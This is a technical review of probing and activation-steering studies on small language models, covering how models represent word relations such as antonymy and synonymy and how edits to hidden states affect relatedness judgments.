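Diera and Scherp trained linear probes on the base models Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to classify the type of relation between two words. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, and no dictionary form appeared in both sets. They then put each pair in three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", which made 15,000 examples. The probe's input was the average hidden state over all tokens in a sentence.

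The table gives the average accuracy over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. Guessing among the five classes would score 0.20.

| Relation and example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym: happy, sad | 0.65 (0.68) | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.91 (0.98) |
| Hyponym: dog, beagle | 0.55 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.64) | 0.80 (0.84) |
| Hypernym: dog, animal | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.52 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.75) |
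| Synonym: happy, joyful | 0.46 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.72 (0.74) |
| Unrelated: dog, table | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.62 (0.68) | 0.86 (0.93) |

Even the smallest model scored well above chance on every relation. Antonyms were the easiest class in all three models. Diera and Scherp describe synonyms as the hardest, which holds for Pythia and GPT-2, but Llama's average was lower for hypernyms. No layer stood out clearly. GPT-2's average for synonyms was only 0.04 higher than Pythia's, which could be due to chance with about 200 test pairs per class. The reported 95% intervals for these averages are ±0.02 or ±0.03, which is probably too narrow if the calculation treated the three sentences for each pair as independent.

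Splitting the data by dictionary form prevents the probe from memorising test words, but the probe may still have relied on properties of single words. Adjectives make up 11% of the dataset's words, and WordNet gives hypernyms and hyponyms only for nouns and verbs. A probe that recognises an adjective can therefore rule out two of the five classes. If adjectives were more common among the antonyms than the synonyms, this would also help explain why antonyms were easier to classify.

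Using random pairs as the unrelated class doesn't remove such cues. A stricter control would rearrange the antonym pairs, for example by turning hot–cold and big–small into hot–small and big–cold. Both classes would then contain the same words in different combinations. Diera and Scherp also don't compare their probes with an untrained model or fixed word vectors, so it is unclear how much of the score in the small models comes from the models' training.

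Swapping the two words partly tests whether a probe detects the direction of a relation. If it does, swapping dog and beagle should change its prediction from hyponym to hypernym. At the best layer, the swap reduced accuracy on hyponym pairs from 0.67 to 0.43 in Pythia, from 0.74 to 0.45 in GPT-2 and from 0.89 to 0.65 in Llama. Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on hypernym pairs and by at most 0.04 on unrelated pairs. Diera and Scherp interpret this as a bias in how models represent hierarchies. The probe could also have learned to predict "hyponym" whenever it detected a word with a narrow meaning, such as beagle, in either position.

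Accuracy also depended on the wording of the sentence. Llama's average across relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and to 0.55 with only the two words. Diera and Scherp attribute the drop to the probe's calibration, partly because accuracy at the best layer held up better. Whatever the cause, a probe trained on a few sentences needs further testing before it can be relied on with others.

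The study's comparison of probes with cosine similarity also needs care. Cosine similarity hardly separated synonyms from antonyms, and in the later layers it was close to 1 for nearly all pairs. But the cosines were computed from words alone, while the probes read sentences, so the input differed as well as the method. A direction shared by all hidden states could also have produced such high similarities. Cosines computed from the same sentences, after centring the hidden states, would make a fairer comparison.

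### Editing the features that a probe reads

Diera and Scherp also tested whether they could change the probe's prediction. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 32,768. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest weights in a probe trained on the autoencoder features. They chose 296 features in Pythia and GPT-2 and 256 in Llama, less than 1% of the total.

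In one test, they added a relation's features to unrelated pairs and measured the increase in the share that the probe assigned to that relation. In the other, they set the features to zero in pairs that had the relation and measured how often the probe's answer changed from correct to incorrect. In both tests, the probe had to choose one of the four relations, with no option for "unrelated".

| Relation | Pythia-70M, added / removed | GPT-2, added / removed | Llama 3.1 8B, added / removed |
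|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.24 |
| Antonym | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Hypernym | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.35 |
| Hyponym | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.41 |

The edits worked reliably only in Llama. Adding antonym features made the probe classify an additional 79% of Llama's unrelated pairs as antonyms, but only an additional 3% of GPT-2's. The effects in Pythia were larger than in GPT-2 but less stable. Adding antonym features to Pythia's hidden states raised the probe's standardised margin for antonymy by 0.17 (95% interval ±0.15), compared with 1.88 in Llama.

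Size alone can't explain this pattern, because the edits had more effect in Pythia-70M than in the larger GPT-2. Each model also had its own pre-trained autoencoders, and some may have captured the relations better than others. The weak results therefore don't prove that small models lack features for these relations.

In Llama, several features seem to carry the same information about hypernyms. Adding hypernym features raised the share of "hypernym" verdicts by 69 percentage points, but removing them changed a correct verdict in only 35% of pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that the probe could still detect the relation from the remaining features. Removing antonym features had a larger effect, eliminating 62% of antonym verdicts.

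These results provide little evidence about what the model itself does. For a linear probe, changing each feature j by Δzⱼ changes a class's score by exactly Σ wⱼ Δzⱼ, where wⱼ is the feature's weight for that class. Diera and Scherp chose features with large weights, so a change in the probe's prediction shows only that the edit changed those features enough to alter it.

Diera and Scherp also edited the same number of random features, which had less than 10% of the effect. This shows that the choice of features affects the probe's output, but some difference is expected because random features have smaller weights on average and most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero for any given input. They don't claim an effect on the model's predictions. To show one, they would have to put the edited state back into the model and measure next-token probabilities.

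### The same Llama model, with opposite results for antonyms

Cao and colleagues also tested the base Llama 3.1 8B on types of relation, but with far lower scores. Their probe is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the two word vectors through a learned matrix W(r) for each relation r:

score(r) = xᵀ W(r) y

The probe turns these scores into probabilities the same way a linear probe does. It can represent a relation's direction because swapping x and y generally changes the score. With 4,096 entries in each vector, a single matrix has nearly 17 million weights.

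They took nouns from sentences that experts had labelled with WordNet senses, and paired each noun only with nouns from other sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together, and the probe had to compare them itself. For each relation, they calculated the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

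| | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How Llama read the words | together in one sentence | in separate sentences |
| Hidden states | average over the sentence, all layers | each word's own state, last layer |
| Probe | linear | bilinear |
| Words | nouns, verbs and adjectives | nouns |
| Antonym data | 1,000 word pairs | 137 pairs of senses |
| Measure | accuracy | F1 above random vectors |
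| Antonym score | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Synonym score | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Both studies used the same model, so these differences must come from the data, the probe or the measure. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, especially because Diera and Scherp used the same number of pairs for each class, while antonyms made up only about 4% of Cao and colleagues' examples. But the different measures can't explain why antonyms were the easiest relation in one study and among the hardest in the other.

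A shortage of antonyms is one likely reason. The 137 pairs of senses correspond to 125 pairs of dictionary forms. Cao and colleagues divided the words into four parts and tested on each part in turn. If the words were spread evenly, about 70 of the 125 pairs would have both words in the training set and about 8 would have both in the test set. Seeing the same nouns in many sentences doesn't add new antonym pairs. Diera and Scherp had about 800 pairs for training and could include adjectives such as happy and sad.

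Putting both words in one sentence probably mattered too. When Llama reads "The word hot relates to cold", the hidden state at "cold" can contain information about how the two words are related. Cao and colleagues excluded pairs from the same sentence because appearing together could give the probe a shortcut. Their design therefore better tests how individual words are arranged, while Diera and Scherp's also measures what the model computes from the pair. Giving both probes the same pairs, once together and once apart, would show how much each factor contributes.

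The poor result for synonyms is harder to attribute to a lack of examples, because Cao and colleagues had 1,637 pairs of senses. The probe's bilinear form may be partly responsible. For a given word, a bilinear score increases steadily in one direction, so each comparison between two relations divides the space with a flat boundary. If a word's synonyms lie in a small region around it, a distance probe would suit them better. Cao and colleagues recommend trying non-linear probes. They also removed pairs with the same dictionary form, such as bird and birds, which would have been easy to recognise.

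The studies agree that synonyms are harder for probes than most other relations, and that probes handle the direction of a relation poorly. Cao and colleagues counted how often a probe gave the right relation for a pair of words and the matching reverse relation when they swapped the words. The best result was 0.18, for hypernyms in Llama, after subtracting the random-vector score.

The probe's controlled F1 was higher with Llama than with fastText for hypernyms (0.25 against 0.12) and unrelated pairs (0.46 against 0.36). For synonyms both scored 0.10, and for antonyms fastText scored 0.16, slightly more than Llama. Llama's highest score was for unrelated pairs, so the probe was better at detecting whether nouns were related than at identifying how.

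Cao and colleagues say their results partially support the distinction between relatedness and similarity. They treat synonymy as a clear case of similarity and the four hierarchical and part–whole relations as examples of relatedness. But a word and its hypernym, such as dog and animal, are also similar in kind, so the better score for hypernyms doesn't show that a model represents relatedness better than similarity. The study also includes no small model trained to predict the next token. Its smallest language model, ModernBERT, has 395 million parameters but learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

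### Relations from the angles between probes

Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each of six moral concepts, including care, loyalty and authority, to distinguish sentences about that concept from neutral ones. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors then measured how closely the concepts were related in the model, without a probe trained on pairs of concepts. This measure doesn't identify the type of relation.

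In the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between the six moral probes was 0.26. The average was only 0.013 between six probes for other properties, such as tense and number, although these classified their sentences equally well. The moral concepts therefore shared something that the other properties didn't, but it may have been emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional and the study has no matching set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

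The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the angles. If every probe compares its concept with the same neutral set, all the weight vectors partly point away from that set. With a shared set, the average cosine for non-moral concepts rose to 0.53, higher than for the moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this by matching each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence, similar in topic and grammar.

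The angles between probe directions can be used for triplet judgments, which are judgments of which of two concepts is closer to a third. At layer 7, the cosine with authority was 0.33 for loyalty and 0.19 for care, so loyalty was closer. But each probe had 2,049 weights and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions could separate the sentences perfectly. Retraining on resampled sentences often turned a direction by more than 30 degrees. The study includes no human triplet judgments to test the ranking. There was also no evidence in the angles of the two groups that moral psychologists distinguish, although with only six concepts the test couldn't have reached the usual level of significance.

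In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson's probes separated each of the six concepts from neutral text almost perfectly, but clustering the hidden states of the moral sentences without labels hardly recovered the concepts. This resembles Diera and Scherp's contrast between probes and cosine similarity. However, these probes had an easier task, because they had to detect moral content in whole sentences rather than the relation between two words.

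These angles may not be a reliable measure of relatedness, because the directions seem to depend heavily on how the sentences were written. Reblitz-Richardson calculated new directions in OLMo-2 7B from a second dataset of 30 short scenarios written by other researchers, this time by subtracting average hidden states. The old and new directions for the same concept had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for different concepts within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41, although a shared neutral set may have inflated this figure. A ranking such as loyalty over care would be more convincing if it also appeared in directions from independently written sentences.

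## Interventions on hidden states and their effect on judgments

A limited search found no study that edits the hidden states of a base model with up to about 3 billion parameters and measures how its relatedness judgments change. Diera and Scherp edited two such models but evaluated the edits with a probe, not by the models' answers. The closest study that measures a model's answers is *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), which edited single words in Llama 3.2 3B and measured which of two opposite adjectives the model then preferred for them. Its prompts are written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so it may have used the instruction-tuned version. Other edits of similarity judgments involve larger tuned models, and the edits that work in small models change relations stated in the prompt.

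### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest edit adds a steering vector v to a hidden state h while the model processes a prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α reverses its direction. The later layers then compute from h′ instead of h, and the experimenter measures the answer margin as usual.

A common way to find v is to take the difference in means. The experimenter averages the hidden states from texts that express a concept and subtracts the average from texts that don't. If the two sets of texts are well matched, features they share, such as grammar and format, cancel out. Cowley and colleagues made their vectors for water and temperature words this way, with 72 contrasting prompts per concept. To check a vector, they added it while the model was writing and tested whether the text turned to the concept. They didn't edit any judgments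 about how the concepts are related.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs the information along it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the language a model writes in, uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is an average hidden state. If h = (3, 4), μ = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0), the result is (1, 4). The edited state has the average value along d and keeps everything at right angles to it. If the model's choices stay the same, it either doesn't use the removed information or has another copy elsewhere.

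An experimenter can also swap one concept's hidden state for another's. If a prompt asks whether bus or road is closer to car, replacing the state at "car" with the state for "street" should make "road" more likely. This changes everything the state contains, so it can't show which part holds relatedness. A narrower swap takes the state from prompt B and replaces only its component along d with the one from prompt A:

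h′ = h(B) + ((h(A) − h(B)) · d) d

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien, a researcher at the organisation SaferAI, describes this test for gender in the base models GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B. The prompts were pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The success rate is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

(p(swap) − p(B)) / (p(A) − p(B))

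Suppose "pink" has a probability of 0.10 after the "her" prompt and 0.02 after the "his" prompt. If the swap raises the probability after the "his" prompt to 0.08, the success rate is 0.75. *CausalGym* (2024), a collection of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing such methods, measures the effect as a log odds-ratio instead. With two possible answers, the log odds-ratio is the change in the answer margin, so it also works for triplets.

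A direction that separates examples well doesn't always steer the model well. Fabien found that ordinary probes mostly failed to find the direction that GPT-J-6B used for gender, although they did better in a version of GPT-2 with about a quarter as many parameters. The difference in means worked almost as well as a much slower specialised method. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions. A variant of the difference in means separated the examples best, but adding it scored only 0.156 on the steering test and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probe directions scored up to 0.530.

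### Why adding one vector to all three concepts doesn't work

Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector v to the anchor a and to both options, b and c. The distance between the anchor and b is then

|(a + v) − (b + v)| = |a − b|

The distance to c stays the same too. No choice based on Euclidean distance can change, however large v is.

Shifting every hidden state by the same vector can change their raw cosines, which depend on where the vectors lie relative to zero. In the earlier example of a direction shared by all hidden states, centring the vectors was such a shift, and it reversed the choice. The model's answer could also change, since its later layers may do something other than compare distances. But the change wouldn't show that one concept had moved closer to another.

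To alter the comparison itself, an edit has to act on one of the concepts, on the weight of a dimension, or on the hidden state where the model forms its answer. Moving only the anchor gives

|a + αv − c|² − |a + αv − b|² = |a − c|² − |a − b|² + 2α v · (b − c)

The left side measures how much closer b is than c. It changes in proportion to the strength α, and the change reverses when α changes sign. For a given length of v, the effect is largest when v points along b − c. Moving an option has a less predictable effect. If an experimenter pushes bus towards car, the distance between them shrinks until bus reaches car, then grows again if the push continues.

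An edit at the final token can change the answer without changing how the model represents the concepts. Just before the output, the margin between two single-token options b and c is h · (w(b) − w(c)), where h is the hidden state and w(b) and w(c) are the options' output vectors. Adding αv to h changes the margin by the same amount, αv · (w(b) − w(c)), for every anchor, so the edit makes one option more likely whether or not it is more related to the anchor.

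### Changing the weight of a dimension

Suppose each object has two coordinates, one for kind (1 for fruit, 0 for artefacts) and one for size. The orange is at (1, 0.2), the watermelon at (1, 0.9) and the tennis ball at (0, 0.2). Let w be the weight of kind in the squared distance:

D = w × (difference in kind)² + (difference in size)²

With the orange as the anchor and w = 1, D is 0.49 for the watermelon and 1 for the tennis ball, so the watermelon is closer. Reducing w to 0.25 lowers D for the tennis ball to 0.25 but leaves D for the watermelon at 0.49, so the tennis ball is closer. The choice switches when w falls below 0.49.

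If a model represents kind along a direction d, an experimenter can change its weight by shrinking that component in all three hidden states:

h′ = h − (1 − s)((h − μ) · d) d

Scaling each state's component along d by s multiplies squared differences along d by s², so s = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.25. Setting s to 0 removes the direction. Applying the same edit to all three concepts can therefore change the choice, as long as the edit rescales a dimension instead of shifting every state by the same amount.

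Changing the anchor shows whether the edit changed the weight. If the anchor is a basketball at (0, 0.9) and the two options stay the same, the tennis ball is closer with equal weights, at 0.49 against 1 for the watermelon. With a weight of 0.25 for kind, the watermelon is closer, at 0.25 against 0.49. The same edit should therefore favour the tennis ball when the anchor is an orange and the watermelon when it is a basketball. An edit that favours the tennis ball in both cases has probably just made the words "tennis ball" more likely. When both options are fruits, such as a lemon and a watermelon, changing the weight of kind shouldn't affect the choice.

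### Editing a single word in Llama 3.2 3B

Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model for triplet judgments in which the two options were opposites. For example, they asked whether it associated "piano" more with "beautiful" or "ugly", began its reply with "I find piano to be more", and compared the probabilities of the two adjectives. They repeated this for 360 words on 32 scales, including soft–hard.

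For each scale, they subtracted the vectors for ten words from the vectors for their opposites, such as "terrible" from "great", and averaged the differences to get the scale's vector. They then measured how far each of the 360 words extended along this vector at layer 8. On every scale, these positions correlated with ratings by a sample of Americans, with correlations from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

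The researchers edited a judgment by adding a scale's vector to the hidden states of the word being judged, at both places where it appeared in the prompt. This vector was 0.33 times as long as the hidden state. They did not edit the final token, so the edit could affect the answer only through information that later layers took from the edited word.

Their main test measured how much an edit along one scale changed the model's judgments on other scales. For example, they steered "piano" towards "beautiful" and checked whether the model became more likely to call it "soft". The higher the cosine between two scales' vectors, the more an edit along one scale changed judgments on the other.

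The formula for a moved anchor predicts this pattern. Here the word is the anchor, the options are soft and hard, and the change is proportional to v · (b − c), which depends on the angle between the two scales. The result connects the arrangement of the vectors to the model's choice between two options, but it doesn't prove that the model compares distances, because comparing dot products would give the same result. Generic damage is an unlikely explanation, because its effects wouldn't follow the angles between scales.

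Kozlowski and Boutyline report similar results for Qwen3 1.7B. In Llama 3.1 70B, the edits had much weaker effects, both on the edited scale and on the others, so small models may be easier to steer this way. The main test used only one strength and averaged the effects of adding and subtracting the vector, so it doesn't show how the effect grows with strength or whether adding and subtracting each work on their own. The options were also always opposite adjectives. A more general test would be whether an edit can change which word the model judges closer to car, bus or road. The words "I find piano to be more" are an ordinary start to a sentence, so the experiment should be easy to repeat on a base model.

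### Steering larger models between size and kind

The group that mapped the answers of 77 open models also tested whether edits can change which kind of similarity a model uses (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*). They used 46 roughly spherical objects, 25 artefacts and 21 fruits and vegetables. Both kinds covered about the same range of sizes, so an object's kind did not indicate its size. For 2,500 of the 45,540 possible triplets, models chose which of two objects was more similar to a third. The three models, Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, were instruction-tuned and far larger than the small models considered here.

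Two of the methods changed only the prompt. One told the model to judge by size or by kind, and the other gave it solved triplets first. Three more methods edited the hidden state at the final token:

- For a task vector, the researchers took the whole hidden state from the end of a prompt with 14 solved triplets and one unsolved triplet. They put it in place of the hidden state at the end of a prompt with just an unsolved triplet, which makes this a state swap.
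- For the difference in means, they took the hidden state after a list of triplets organised by size and the one after a list organised by kind. They subtracted one from the other and added the result.
- With a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the feature with the highest average activity over 20 prompts for size or kind. They added 50 times its direction at layer 20. They did this only in the 9-billion-parameter model, because no suitable autoencoder was available for the 27-billion-parameter one.

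For task vectors and the difference in means, the researchers chose the best layer on 200 pairs of prompts and tested it on 2,400 others, so the choice of layer didn't inflate the scores.

Prompting produced more correct choices than the edits in all three models, for both size and kind. The ranking of the edits depended on the task. For size, task vectors were slightly more accurate than the difference in means in every model, and the sparse autoencoder was more accurate than both in the model where the researchers tested it. For kind, the difference in means was more accurate than task vectors in the two larger models, but the two methods did not differ reliably in the smallest.

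When the prompt asked only which object was "most similar", the models tended to judge by kind. Studdiford and colleagues turned the choices into two-dimensional maps by ordinal embedding and compared these with maps from people who had judged by size or by kind. After alignment, the models' maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with the human map for kind and at 0.50 to 0.57 with the one for size. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the only model they tested with every method. In every row after the first, one column shows the results of steering the model towards kind and the other shows the results of steering it towards size.

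| Method | Fit to human kind map | Fit to human size map |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Instruction | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Solved examples | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Task vector | 0.54 | not significant |
| Difference in means | 0.52 | not significant |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The sparse autoencoder edit was the only one that produced judgments with a statistically significant fit to the human size map, but judgments from the neutral question fit just as well. Telling the model to judge by size didn't improve the fit either. A model can judge size accurately without matching people, because people rely on remembered sizes and may still consider what kind of thing each item is.

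On kind, all three edits fitted the human map less well than the neutral question did. This may be due to the prompt format rather than the vectors, because the edited prompts contained no question in words, only the object names with "+" and "OR" between them. A fairer baseline would be the same bare prompt without an edit.

The sparse autoencoder may also have done poorly because of how the researchers chose its feature. The most active feature on prompts about size could respond to any list of objects, so a better choice might be the feature whose activation differs most between size and kind prompts. There may also be no single feature to find. In the tuned Gemma-2-2B, Cowley and colleagues compared the 20 most active features for boiling water with those for 100 °C and found none in common.

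Studdiford and colleagues gave each triplet in only one order and report no control with random vectors. All three edits act at the final token, after the model has read the objects' names, so they can change how the model compares the objects but not the hidden states of the objects themselves. The results therefore show that prompting was the better way to choose between size and kind in these models, but not what would happen if the weight of kind were changed in those hidden states.

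### Similarity and category membership

Editing similarity could also change other judgments. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked tuned models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the right answer depends only on whether a corgi is a kind of dog.

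The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, answered 79% or 84% of the questions correctly, depending on which similarity measure the researchers used to choose the pairs. But its preference for "yes" also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with a similarity measure based on human odd-one-out choices. On that measure, a bee is closer to birds in general (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so similarity can bias the model towards the wrong answer.

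Rodriguez and colleagues then trained a method to find a subspace of the hidden state that transfers one prompt's answer to another prompt when copied across. The subspaces it found reflected both category membership and similarity, and the researchers conclude that models entangle the two. An edit that brings bee closer to bird might therefore also make the model more willing to treat a bee as a bird. The researchers tested only tuned models because the base versions did worse on these questions in early experiments.

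### Editing relations that the prompt states

Edits have also changed a model's answers about relations described in its input. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) used descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." They trained a probe in which the distance between two objects represents how directly they are related, and the direction from one to the other represents the type of relation.

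To edit an answer, the researchers mapped the probe's direction for a relation back into the model's hidden-state space, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state of the correct object. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, adding the vector made the model more likely to choose that object, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. Because they changed only the correct object's hidden state, the vector may only have marked that object as the answer. A stricter test would add the vector to a wrong object and check whether the model then chose it.

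Distance is this probe's closest equivalent to relatedness, but errors in distance didn't predict how well the model answered. Only errors in relation type did, and the edits changed relation type as well as distance. The researchers also trained probes on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that probe scores rose with model size, but they edited only the Llama model.

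Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered the small instruction-tuned model Llama-3.2-3B. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", added a vector for a spatial relation at the final token, and asked where the object was. The model answered with the steered direction in 446 of 600 cases (74.3%). The success rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and only 5% for behind. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is difficult because it takes several tokens, but this doesn't explain the much lower rate for "behind".

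A reply counted as a success whenever it contained the right word, and the vector was added just before the model produced that word. The edit may therefore have made "above" more likely without changing the model's judgment of where the cup is. Asking which object is higher would be a better test, because the answer would name an object rather than the relation.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) has stronger controls and uses three small models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts state facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and the model must pick the colour of the person in the question. The researchers removed the component of the hidden states along one direction and then restored it with a direction from other examples. In all three models, this brought the difference between the answers' scores closer to its original value than reversing the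 sign or using a random vector of equal length did. Even the smallest GPT-2 can therefore contain a direction that affects which stated relation it uses.

These edits don't show that stored relatedness can be changed. A cup can be above a table in one prompt and below it in the next, so the model has to get the relation from the text. How strongly *cup* is related to *table* comes from training and should influence the model even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated their descriptions at random so that the models couldn't have learned the relations beforehand. They also found that the subspaces for these relations hardly overlapped with the model's word vectors before it processes context. An edit in such a subspace could reverse which object is on the left without bringing the two concepts closer in meaning.

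Editing a stored fact is a closer comparison. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) changes sparse autoencoder features to replace the concept and the relation in a question. In one case, the researchers steered a model from a question about the language of China toward the capital of Nigeria. Its top answer was Lagos, a large Nigerian city, instead of the capital, Abuja. The edit made the model retrieve a different association, but it wasn't designed to change how strongly the model connects Nigeria with either city.

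### What a convincing edit must show

If an edit changes relatedness, a stronger edit should shift the answer margin further, at least over a moderate range. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tests this for judgments of whether an answer is correct. The researchers added a direction to the hidden states at seven doses, from −1 to +1 standard deviations of the hidden states along that direction. The margin between "Yes" and "No" rose by 2.39 per unit of dose, compared with 0.002 for a direction from shuffled labels and 0.0001 for random directions.

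Going from the lowest dose to the highest increased the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points, so looking only at the chosen answers would have made the effect seem much smaller. The margin rose by 1.30 per unit when the answers were the letters A and B, but by only 0.46 when the letters were swapped. Near the end of the network, the slope for the swapped letters turned slightly negative. A triplet test should therefore use both orders of the options and more than one layer.

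The effect of an edit levels off at high strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the presence of a concept in a model's output followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. A flat response at high strength is therefore not evidence that an edit has no effect, but experimenters should also test strengths low enough that the response still increases with strength.

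Reversing the vector should reverse the shift. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports that a vector for pressure raised the probability that a 2-billion-parameter model would take a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a vector for calm lowered it to 44.8%. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the effects were reversed, with pressure lowering the probability from 15.8% to 11.8% and calm raising it to 27.2%. The test used only four prompts, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. But the smaller model's results show why the experimenter has to predict the direction of the change beforehand, rather than only check that the probability changes.

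The shift should also be larger than the effect of random vectors of equal length. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers a Qwen model between two styles of moral reasoning, a learned direction moved the margin by 1.72 on average. Two random vectors moved it by 0.78 and 0.64, more than a third as much. These averages ignore sign, so random shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) kept the sign when it compared directions in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the learned direction had an effect of +9.1 percentage points and a random one had an effect of −0.8.

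Two random vectors are too few to show that a learned vector's effect is unusual. If the learned vector were no better than a random one, it would still have the largest effect of the three a third of the time. With 19 random vectors, it would have the largest effect only 5% of the time.

Random vectors are also a fairly weak control. In the 2,048-dimensional hidden states of *Steering the Language Axis*, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction under test, and it may barely affect anything the model uses. A difference in means computed from shuffled triplet labels is a stricter control, because it comes from the same hidden states and the same method as the direction under test.

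The edit should not affect unrelated triplets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) made vectors for single words, including "bank", "clinic" and "guilt". These vectors shifted continuations of prompts about neighbouring words towards the target word. Continuations of prompts about mathematics, code and ordinary prose changed only in small details, such as "half empty" in place of "mostly empty". These are individual examples, whereas a triplet test can compare the average shift in margin on targeted and unrelated triplets.

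Kozlowski and Boutyline's results make it harder to decide which triplets are unrelated. In Llama 3.2 3B, three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 scales' vectors, compared with about 9% if the vectors had all been at right angles. An edit along beautiful–ugly will therefore affect many other scales, and some of this spillover is part of what the model has learned about beauty. To test an edit to the anchor fairly, the experimenter can choose control triplets before looking at any answers, picking those for which v · (b − c) is close to zero.

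Finally, an edited model should still write normal text. An edit can bring the margin between two options closer to zero by damaging the model, which could look like a change in relatedness. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* therefore also tracks cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Measuring cross-entropy requires only ordinary text, so it works for a base model that can't follow instructions. If cross-entropy rises sharply at the same dose where the triplet choices change, the edit may have damaged the model instead of changing how it relates the concepts.

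## What the findings suggest for representation engineering

A researcher who tries to change only one concept in a language model may also change related concepts. If the vectors for car and bus overlap, an edit that makes a model less likely to write about cars will probably make it less likely to write about buses too.

### How an edit spreads to related concepts

Let v be the direction for the edited concept and u the direction for a related one, both scaled to length 1. Adding αv to a hidden state h changes its component along u by

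u · (h + αv) − u · h = α (u · v) = α cos(u, v)

If the directions for car and bus have a cosine of 0.6, adding 5 units of the car direction also adds 3 units along the bus direction. If the cosine were 0, the bus component would stay the same.

The experimenter can avoid this by using only the part of v at right angles to u:

v′ = v − (u · v) u

Adding this vector leaves the bus component unchanged but moves the state only 0.64 units towards car. Moving it 5 units therefore requires adding 7.8 times v′, which has a length of 6.25 instead of 5, and a longer vector is more likely to disrupt the model. Protecting taxi, lorry and road as well would shorten v′ further, and what remains might no longer represent cars. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore allows some change along the other directions. It looks for the edited state that reaches the target with the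 lowest average squared change along them.

The formula describes only the edited layer. Later layers can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect, so experimenters need to measure the spill-over in the model's answers.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine was a good guide to how much Kozlowski and Boutyline's edits along one scale affected others. Their results for Qwen3 1.7B show why the choice of measure matters. Many side effects seemed close to zero when they measured them in probabilities, because the model had started out almost certain, but this cluster of near-zero effects disappeared once they used a logarithmic scale. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02, for example, changes the log-odds by 0.70.

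*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a weaker link. The effect that steering one concept had on another correlated with the distance between their centres in a learned map, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes. Distance therefore accounted for about 42% of the variation for emotions and 18% for story themes.

The largest set of measurements is evidence against relying on cosine to predict the side effects of steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness. A separate model then scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random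 directions. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23%.

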